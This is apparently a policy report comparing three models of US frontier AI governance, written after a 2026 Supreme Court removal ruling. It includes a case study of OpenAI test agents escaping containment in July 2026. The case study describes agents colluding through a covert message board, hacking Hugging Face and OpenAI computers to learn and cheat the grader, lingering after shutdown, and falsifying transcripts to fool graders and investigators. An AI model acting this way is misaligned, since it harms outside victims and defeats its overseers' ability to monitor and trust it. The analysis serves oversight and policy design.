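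Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented. According to The Regulatory Review's *Independent Agencies Get a Second Opinion* (2026), she defended commissions as Congress's considered judgement about which decisions to keep out of partisan control, and warned that policy would become more subject to "presidential whim". Roberts replied that when officials use power badly, the people should know whom to blame. His reply works better for an order to halt a frontier AI model, which the public can see and judge, than for a test result, because voters cannot blame a president for suppressing a warning they never heard about.

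Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with Roberts but noted that Congress gave the commissions great power because it believed the president would not control them, and that the president now effectively holds that power too. Congress has yet to write a frontier AI law, so it can take this into account. Creating an AI commission with the old dismissal rule would be risky. In earlier cases the Court removed the unlawful protection and left the rest of the statute in force, so the president could gain control of powers that Congress had meant to keep from the White House.

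The Federal Reserve is an exception, but an AI regulator could hardly use it. On the same day, the Court ruled against Trump's attempt to fire a Fed governor. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) interprets that ruling as upholding the governors' protection because of the Fed's distinct history. Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, describes it more narrowly, as a finding that the administration had not let her argue her case. On either reading, an AI regulator would lack the Fed's historical connection to an eighteenth-century national bank.

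Commentators disagree about how much *Slaughter* changed. Tech Policy Press' *The Supreme Court's Decision in Trump v. Slaughter Is Misguided* expects a relatively minor increase in presidential power, because presidents already steered commissions through appointments. Transformer's *SCOTUS killed the independent agency. AI governance doesn’t need one* goes further, arguing that no federal agency was ever truly independent.

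The ruling makes little difference to the three bills before Congress, because the president can already dismiss the Commerce Secretary. It matters more to people who wanted a single regulator in the form of an independent commission, because it removed the main legal protection they were counting on. It also affects White House coordination, because the FTC's chairman helps lead the Super Intelligence Force, and the president could now dismiss a commissioner for objecting to how the chairman used the agency's powers.

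### White House review of rules

Trump had started to tighten control of the commissions well before the ruling. His order of February 18, 2025, *Ensuring Accountability for All Agencies* (Federal Register, 2025), requires independent agencies to send every significant rule, draft and final, to an office within OMB before publishing it. Ordinary departments already had to do this. Where the law allows, OMB can also bar independent agencies from spending money on particular activities. Each agency must have a White House liaison, and its head must regularly consult White House staff on policy. The order exempts monetary policy.

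Another clause makes the president's and the attorney general's reading of the law binding on every executive branch employee. If the attorney general decided that the undefined phrase "loss of control" in the July FRONTIER text covered only models nobody could ever shut down, the AI regulator's staff would need permission to adopt a broader meaning in their rules or argue for one in court.

The order's review procedure covers regulations, so it would not obviously apply to a test report. A White House that wanted to influence test reports would have to do so another way, such as by choosing who leads the testers or having the testers report to White House staff.

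### What Congress can still protect

The Congressional Research Service lists several tools that remain available after the ruling, including Senate confirmation, voting rules for commissions and procedures an agency must follow before it acts. Congress has used the table's other protections elsewhere in government.

| Protection | What it could do for an AI body | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
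| Senate confirmation | Let senators question and reject a proposed head | The president can rely on an acting head, as at CISA |
| Minimum attendance or a supermajority vote | Force a commission's majority to win over a member of the other party | It slows decisions, and the president can now dismiss opponents |
| Budget fixed in law | Pay for testing without a new vote each year | The head may refuse to spend the money |
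| Duty to publish | Make a summary of each test public by a set date | Officials can classify too much or miss the date |
| Inspector general | Investigate pressure on testers and tell Congress | The president can dismiss the inspector |
| Direct reports to Congress | Send findings to committees without White House clearance | Committees may ignore them |

A fixed budget protects an agency from Congress better than from the president. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau gets its money from the Federal Reserve, outside the congressional appropriations process. But in February 2025 Russell Vought, Trump's budget director and the bureau's acting head, declined to take its next instalment. Congress could better protect AI model testing by requiring the government to spend a stated amount on it, because Trump's February 2025 executive order lets OMB restrict an agency's spending only in ways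 consistent with law.

Inspectors general have also proved easy to remove. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about seventeen of them without giving Congress the notice the law requires. A federal judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate them.

Voting rules suit slow decisions, such as setting an audit standard, but they would be dangerous for an emergency order because two absent commissioners could prevent the commission from stopping a model.

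A duty to publish looks like the most useful way to protect findings from suppression. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has never questioned general procedural rules for how agencies do their work. Congress could require a public summary within, say, 60 days of each test. Any details that would help an attacker would go in a secret annex for congressional committees. CAISI's superiors can now suppress a result by saying nothing. Under this rule, they would have to miss a legal deadline or publish something false to suppress it, and testers who knew the truth could tell Congress.

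A single regulator could have a duty to publish its reasons whenever it approved a model. A lead agency with a duty to publish would also need a right of access to models, because developers who now volunteer them might stop if bad results became public. White House staff are the hardest to hold to such a duty because much of their advice is confidential. Congress would have to place the duty on the agencies that supply them with test results.

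The ruling may also leave room for a tester independent of the president. In a part of the opinion that five justices joined, the Supreme Court repeated an older distinction between enforcing the law and powers "of an investigative and informative nature", which may simply help Congress do its own job. Congress could therefore try to put model testers in its own branch, alongside GAO, where the president could not dismiss them. They could examine models and publish their findings, but not halt a model. They would probably also need the Justice Department to sue a developer that refused them access, because the Court treats the decision to sue as executive power.

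This would fit the lead-agency model best, since CAISI already tests without giving orders. The testers would lose some influence inside the executive branch, and the NSA and the Pentagon might be slower to share secrets with them. Their legal position would also be uncertain if they stayed in Commerce, because the Congressional Research Service thinks the reasoning in *Slaughter* might eventually weaken job protections for ordinary civil servants.

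### Depending on the companies

An agency can be independent of the president and still be too close to the industry it oversees. Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve its industry's interests instead of the public's. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Capture rarely requires bribery, because an agency that depends on companies for information and staff already has reasons to be lenient.

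If CAISI found, two weeks before a release, that a model had hidden files from its testers, the testers would have a reason to soften their report, because the developer gave them access voluntarily and could refuse next time. A regulator with a legal right of access would not have this problem. White House staff also depend on companies, because an accord without penalties works only while the companies choose to keep it.

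Hiring also ties regulators to the companies they oversee. "Almost all of our inspectors have worked for oil companies," an employee in a Louisiana office of the Minerals Management Service (MMS), the offshore drilling regulator, told Interior Department investigators, whose report is quoted in *Structured to Fail?* (Carrigan, 2012). Some inspectors were lifelong friends of the people they inspected. The investigators found that staff in the office had accepted meals, sports tickets and hunting trips from drilling companies.

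Frontier AI has the same difficulty, since a few companies employ most of the people who know how to train and test the largest models. The White House's removal of a CAISI director who had worked at Anthropic is one way to deal with it, but excluding everyone with that kind of background would rule out many of the best candidates. Congress could instead require new staff to sell their shares in AI companies, stay off cases involving a former employer and wait before going back. White House coordination needs such rules at least as much as the other options because so many of its advisers are temporary.

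The SAFE AI Act proposes placing government evaluators inside the companies. They would see more than visiting testers, but they could also come to think like the companies' staff. Carrigan recalls that before the 2008 financial crisis the government had officials on site at the investment bank Lehman Brothers, and the bank still used accounting tricks to hide its debt. Moving evaluators between companies every year or two would reduce this risk, but they would know each company less well.

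Private auditors have an even more direct conflict of interest if the developer pays them. Lawfare compares them to the credit rating agencies whose failures contributed to the 2008 financial crisis, and warns of "safetywashing", in which an ineffective auditor's approval makes a company look safer than it is. The FRONTIER and MONITOR bills and the September accord all rely on private verifiers, and Illinois is the first state to require yearly independent audits. A regulator could choose each company's auditor and charge the company for the audit, but the Super Intelligence Force has no legal power to do this.

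### Promoting an industry while policing it

The standard American example of an agency with both jobs is the Atomic Energy Commission, which a 1954 law required to encourage private nuclear power and to protect the public from its dangers. In hearings that began in 1972, some of the commission's own researchers doubted that reactors' emergency cooling systems would work as the commission assumed. Critics said that an agency so committed to building reactors could not judge them fairly.

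Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974. It gave licensing and inspection to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and research and development to an agency that later became part of the Energy Department. Congress acted partly for safety and partly because it wanted a stronger energy research programme after the 1973 oil embargo.

The split did not change attitudes quickly. Many of the same people did the licensing afterwards, and a presidential inquiry into the 1979 partial meltdown of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania found that the old promotional outlook still influenced the new regulator. The split also gave the regulator no lasting protection from the president. In June 2025 Trump dismissed one of its commissioners, Christopher Hanson, without giving a cause.

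Carrigan ran a broader test of whether agencies with mixed jobs do worse. OMB scored 1,062 federal programmes between 2002 and 2008 on how well they met their goals, and he averaged those scores for each of 144 agencies.

| What the agency does | Number of agencies | Average score out of 100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Regulates and has other work | 38 | 47.9 |
| Only regulates | 11 | 63.3 |
| Does not regulate | 95 | 56.2 |

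Mixed agencies scored about nine points below all other agencies combined, and the gap was much the same after Carrigan controlled for funding and department. Within the mixed agencies, regulatory programmes scored 49.0 and other programmes 48.2. Mixed agencies therefore seem to do both jobs somewhat badly, and the figures do not support the common fear that they neglect regulation in particular.

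Unclear goals only partly explained the mixed agencies' lower scores. About 29% of their staff strongly agreed that they knew how their work related to the agency's goals, compared with 32% elsewhere, but mixed agencies still scored lower after Carrigan accounted for this difference. A later article, *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (2018), found that agencies with more programmes struggle largely because they have to take conflicting stances toward the same people or companies. The Commerce Department would face such a conflict if it helped OpenAI sell a model to a foreign customer while considering whether to suspend that model.

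These results call for some caution. Only 11 agencies were solely regulators. The scores came from the White House budget office under President George W. Bush, and agencies with more conservative reputations scored higher. An agency can also meet its goals without keeping people safe, because it can set itself easy ones. And Congress may give mixed jobs to agencies whose work would have been difficult anyway.

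Carrigan's study of the Minerals Management Service (MMS) complicates the usual lesson further. The Interior Department created the agency in 1982 to collect the government's share of oil and gas revenue, lease the seabed for drilling, and regulate offshore safety. After the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in April 2010, causing an enormous oil spill, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar blamed these "conflicting missions" and divided the agency into three.

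Carrigan found little evidence that revenue collection had weakened safety regulation. The revenue staff worked in a separate division and location because an earlier agency had neglected revenue collection in favour of science. Leasing and safety were much closer together, so one could easily have crowded out the other. But Carrigan attributes the emphasis on drilling mainly to elected politicians. From the mid-1990s, congressional committees held no hearings focused on the agency's safety regulation, and budget increases went mostly to finding and leasing oil. A 2006 law required the agency to offer more than eight million acres for lease within a year. Polls also showed growing support for drilling. Shortly before the explosion, President Obama said that "oil rigs today generally don't cause spills".

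A regulator responsible only for safety would have faced the same pressure. Carrigan also warns that splitting an agency can separate tasks that depend on each other. Before 1982, two agencies shared management of offshore oil and fought over it, and companies removed oil without reporting it.

For AI, this is a reason to keep model testing close to safety standards work, since each needs the other's results. It is not a reason to keep either alongside export promotion, which testers do not need for their work. Congress could put a single regulator outside Commerce, as it did with nuclear licensing. The president would still want American companies to win, but a disagreement between two agency heads is harder to hide than one secretary's private choice between exports and safety. A lead agency could get much of the same benefit if Congress gave CAISI its own budget and a director who did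 not answer to the officials who promote the industry.

White House coordination cannot separate the two jobs. The Super Intelligence Force has both, and when they conflict, its staff can resolve the conflict without telling anyone.

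## The July 2026 agent break-in under each model

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face and later took control of some of OpenAI's own research computers. OpenAI and outside investigators have published detailed accounts, so this case can show what each of the three governance models would have changed.

### What the agents did

OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. It had switched off some safeguards to see the models' full abilities, and it ran each agent in a sealed environment without direct internet access. Many of the tasks may have been impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other came from that group.

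The agents were not supposed to be able to talk to each other. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them used a shared internal service as a message board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. They seem to have wanted mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored so they could cheat. They believed a grader would check how they had reached each answer. OpenAI's version of the evaluation had no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

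An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release carried out most of the break-in, with some help from GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents reached the internet on July 8 and took over parts of Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and 13. On July 19, agents gained administrator access to a cluster of OpenAI's research computers, and an alert that day started OpenAI's response.

OpenAI had earlier warnings. According to its August technical report, an internal team noticed in late May that agents were exchanging messages and reaching the internet. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on call decided they did not need to stop the evaluation. On July 5 responders found that agents had taken administrator control of the shared service. The responders took the service offline and fixed the flaws they knew about, and the evaluations resumed on July 7.

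OpenAI could not have stopped the agents between July 8 and July 19 because it did not know what they were doing, but it was able to stop them once it found out. By July 23 it believed it had shut down the main model's whole family, but on July 29 it found one more version still running. On the scale Stix and colleagues proposed, this was probably a deviation, the mildest degree.

### What the government did

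Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to call the authorities. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced on July 16 that it had reported the intrusion to law enforcement. Paganini's *Reuters: OpenAI Agent Hacked Hugging Face for Days Before Being Detected* (2026), an article on Security Affairs, relays Reuters' finding that someone had alerted the FBI, and Hugging Face had contained the attack, before OpenAI noticed it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but only as a customer worried about its own data. Three days later the two companies compared stolen passwords and other evidence and realised they were probably investigating the same event. OpenAI told the public on July 21.

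It is unclear when OpenAI first told a federal agency. By July 23, OSTP director Michael Kratsios had been briefed and was monitoring the situation, according to Fox Business' *White House monitoring incident after OpenAI models escaped containment* (2026). *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (Combs, 2026) reports that the FBI would not say whether OpenAI had contacted it, and that the National Cyber Director's office had not replied to Combs.

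Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026) reports that in late July OpenAI was also seeking government approval to release its most powerful model. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) identifies this as the model that had just hacked Hugging Face, but OpenAI (2026) stated on July 28 that no model planned for upcoming release had taken part in the hack.

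In early August the White House was working with companies on safety measures that it did not publish, and lawmakers called its strategy "ad-hoc" (Tucker, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, 2026). Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena, and other states asked questions (Axios, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026). On September 10 Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation, and Senator Chris Van Hollen asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they need to judge its models' risks (ABC News, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*, 2026). Later that month President Trump defended his hands-off approach to regulation, citing competition with China (Johnson, *Citing China, President Trump doubles down on hands-off approach to AI regulation*, 2026).

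On October 13 Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds wrote to Jay Clayton and Kratsios that companies and researchers were examining "tens of thousands of incidents" in which models had escaped test environments, evaded monitoring or done other unexpected things. The Senate Commerce Committee released the letter in *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*. The senators wanted CAISI to lead work on standards covering the security of test environments. According to CyberScoop, they also wanted CAISI and the Energy Department's laboratories to test whether models could escape.

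The FTC confirmed in mid-October that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer protection violations. The agency wanted documents on safety incidents and safeguards, among other subjects, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. On November 16 California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*. Three days later 26 House members, seven of them Republicans, announced an AI safety caucus, citing the breach (Smalley 2026, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*).

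None of these accounts describes a federal agency ordering OpenAI to stop a test or change how it isolates its tests. OpenAI and the victim contained the break-in themselves.

### Seven steps under three models

The table's entries are inferences that assume each arrangement was in force and staffed by June 2026. The single regulator has the powers set out in the 2026 bills, mainly the July FRONTIER text. The stronger CAISI has a legal right to examine models and records, and other agencies must act on its findings or publish their reasons for refusing. White House coordination means a task force like the one Trump announced in October.

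| Step | Single regulator | CAISI with present powers | Stronger CAISI | White House coordination | What would have mattered most |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detection | Private verifiers can inspect records; under SAFE, government evaluators work inside the company | Sees what OpenAI chooses to show | Can inspect, but has no duty to watch tests | No duty and no testers | Technical skill |
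| Notification | OpenAI must report serious incidents | OpenAI may report | Can find incidents in records; OpenAI still has no duty to report | Can make agencies share reports; can only press OpenAI for one | Legal power |
| Technical assessment | Can demand records | Needs OpenAI's consent | Can demand records | Can assign CAISI and the NSA, with OpenAI's consent | Legal power and technical skill |
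| Order to stop | Commerce Secretary, for imminent catastrophic risk | None | None of its own | None, but can hold up a release OpenAI wants | Legal power, before July 8 |
| Protection of other targets | Must ask CISA and the FBI | Must ask CISA and the FBI | Can ask, and they must answer | Can direct both | Structure |
| Investigation and penalty | Can fine OpenAI for breaking its rules; SAFE makes developers liable to victims | Can give evidence to the FTC or Justice Department | The same, with better evidence | Can set priorities for both | Legal power |
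| Change of rules | Binding rules after public comment | Voluntary standards | Standards that agencies must apply or explain why not | Orders to agencies and agreements with companies | Legal power |

### Before the break-in

OpenAI had six weeks between the late-May warning and July 8. Evaluators working inside the company, as the SAFE draft proposes, would have had the best chance of acting on the warning in that time. They would still have had to recognize that messages between agents were serious. OpenAI's own staff had more access than any evaluator would, and the leaders who handled the July 5 failure did not understand what the message board meant.

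A verifier under FRONTIER could have examined the same records, but an annual audit might easily have taken place in a different month. MONITOR would have done the least of the three bills because its approval requirement applies only at release. OpenAI's agents had already been on the internet for a day when it released GPT-5.6 on July 9, after working with the government.

The best opportunity to prevent the attack was before OpenAI resumed testing on July 7. The company already knew on July 5 that agents had taken over an internal service. A rule requiring an outside expert to check the repairs before a developer restarts testing after such an event would at least have delayed the evaluation. But the expert might have missed the flaw through which the agents then escaped, because nobody had known about it.

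No model includes that rule automatically. The July FRONTIER text did not list sealed test environments among the subjects a safety framework must cover, and its emergency power requires a finding of imminent catastrophic risk. Agents' misuse of a software package server would hardly have met that standard. SAFE comes closer, because CAISI could write containment into its safety standards and the Secretary could then enforce them. White House staff could have asked OpenAI to wait only if they had known about the July 5 failure, which OpenAI had no duty to report to them.

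### From the break-in to containment

A reporting duty might also have shortened the time the agents were loose. Hugging Face announced on July 16 that an AI agent had attacked it. If OpenAI had already reported the July 5 takeover, an official who read both accounts could have asked OpenAI that day to search its logs. The attack on Hugging Face was over by then, but OpenAI might have found its agents before they took over the research cluster on July 19.

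That assumes the official would have connected the two pieces of information faster than OpenAI, which had both and did not connect them until July 20. It also assumes that a takeover confined to OpenAI's own systems would count as a reportable incident, which is unclear because the July text does not define "loss of control". But only a legal duty could have brought OpenAI's half of the information to an official. A lead agency or the White House could have obtained the other half from the FBI, and most of it was already public.

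An order to stop would have changed little after July 20, because OpenAI ended the evaluation, shut down the models and, on July 25, stopped all training of the main one. The White House also had some influence over OpenAI without a statute. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the White House had told the company to pause the release of more powerful models. It would have much less influence over a developer that had nothing to release, or one that thought a model's internal use was worth more than its sales.

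The governance structure matters most for deciding who is responsible for warning other possible victims. The agents used accounts on four other services during the attack, and Axios reports that they also hacked a customer of the cloud company Modal. They had found previously unknown flaws in commercial software that other organisations may use. OpenAI itself notified the software's maker and the owners of the affected services.

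A Commerce Department regulator would have received OpenAI's report but lacked the staff to warn and help the other companies. CISA already does that work under PPD-41. White House staff could have told CISA, the FBI and Commerce to work from one list of victims. A lead agency could have organised this too, if the others cooperated. Either approach needs only an official who knows about the incident and contacts the agencies, not new powers over OpenAI.

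### Examining what happened

Two METR employees and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and used roughly $400,000 in computing credits from OpenAI. Because they could not read everything, they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which METR describes as "often-unreliable". They could not question the model that had done most of the hacking, because OpenAI had closed off access to it.

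CAISI would have had trouble doing better. Three investigators would have been a tenth of its reported staff, and the work would have arrived without warning. A single regulator built from CAISI would have the same problem until it hired more people. Moving the responsibility from one office to another would not fix the shortage of skill and labour.

Legal access would have helped with a different problem, the investigators' dependence on OpenAI's cooperation. OpenAI chose the dates they could cover, June 26 to July 13, which left out both the May warnings and the July 19 takeover of its own computers. (Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives July 7 as the start, the date from which nearly all the transcripts came.) The company could also remove non-public information from the report. METR acknowledges that its worry about discouraging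 developers from inviting investigators in future influenced some of its judgement calls in the drafting, although it stands by its conclusions.

METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in September that OpenAI had invited the investigation, CyberScoop reports. Some commenters on the LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, objected that no other industry would call such an inquiry independent. One wanted the law to give investigators the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash, for incidents above a set severity.

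METR had already made a milder proposal in July, urging companies to log such incidents and let independent researchers investigate the worst of them, or at least review the company's own work, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A regulator or a stronger CAISI could make that compulsory. The two would differ little at this step, since either could demand the records and publish without asking permission. White House staff could send good people, but OpenAI would still decide what they saw.

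### Penalties and new rules

Combs reports that Timnit Gebru, who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, said she would have expected somebody to go to prison. That was never likely, because nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended the attack. The FTC can pursue a company for misleading its customers about safety, but that is a different wrong from letting agents escape. California's suit addresses the break-in most directly, but it came four months later and from a state rather than the federal government.

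The SAFE draft would fill this gap most directly by making OpenAI liable to Hugging Face for what its agents did. FRONTIER would fine OpenAI only if it had broken a specific duty, such as reporting in time. Under the other two models, only existing legal penalties would apply, though a stronger CAISI could give the FTC or a court better evidence. White House staff could tell the Justice Department to prioritise a case or to leave a favoured company alone.

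The White House acted faster than a regulator probably could have written new rules. Ten weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, six companies signed the September accord, which names unintended hacking. A regulator that began drafting a containment rule in July would probably still have been collecting public comments by then. But neither the accord nor the task force's October call for incident reports set a penalty for companies that didn't comply.

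A regulator might not have acted either. Its head would have worked for a president who was defending light regulation in September, and the bills let that official decide many of the details. Congress could limit that discretion by writing a containment duty into the statute, as Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to do with FRONTIER.

Cilluffo and Sellers (2026), in *The president has called for AI leadership. Here's the mission*, argue that giving somebody clear authority and accountability matters more than whether an AI czar, the "AI Force" that Trump had called for, existing agencies or some combination takes charge. They want developers to report serious incidents quickly and preserve the evidence, and officials to be able to suspend dangerous work. The July case mostly supports this view. Each of these measures would have helped under any competent office, and only the warnings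 to other victims depended much on which office was in charge.

### A faster or hidden break-in

Parts of the attack were already fast. Over the weekend of July 11 and 12, the agents went from running code on one part of Hugging Face's systems to administrator-level control across several in less than 13 hours. A FRONTIER verifier has up to 72 hours to refer a dangerous case to the Commerce Secretary. Even an official who responded to a call immediately would have been acting on outdated information.

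If the agents had also copied their own model to outside computers, shutting down OpenAI's machines would not have ended the incident. In that case, White House staff could have brought in other agencies sooner than a Commerce official could. A single regulator would have helped most before the incident, by requiring equipment that automatically cuts off an evaluation when an agent reaches the internet.

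White House coordination can also lose its organiser just when one is needed. For eight months the chief of staff, Susie Wiles, directed the agencies working on AI. The Information's *White House Moves to Fill 'Void' on AI and Cyber Policy* reports that staff upheavals this autumn left a gap. If an escape had happened during those weeks, the response would have depended on whether anyone else knew whom to call.

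An event the government didn't hear about would favour a different arrangement. In July the government learned about the attack because an outside victim detected the agents and called the authorities. The July 19 takeover affected OpenAI's own computers. If the agents had done only that and OpenAI had kept quiet, neither the White House nor CAISI would have had any way to find out. A reporting duty would have made OpenAI's silence illegal, and evaluators inside the company or an employee with legal protection might have exposed the takeover.

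The agents could also hide things from the company. They experimented with falsifying their own transcripts, and METR found successful small-scale falsification in about 7% of those it evaluated. They did this mainly to fool the automated grader, but falsified transcripts could also mislead an investigator, which would make a legal right to read the logs less useful.

Painter told Congress that AI systems now do much of the monitoring of other AI systems because there are too many agents for people to supervise. METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, for some of its analysis. LessWrong readers noted that in one case an AI analyst failed to make clear that an agent's behaviour had been plainly malicious. Any of the three bodies would need records stored where the agents could not change them, and people able to check the AI's analysis of those records.
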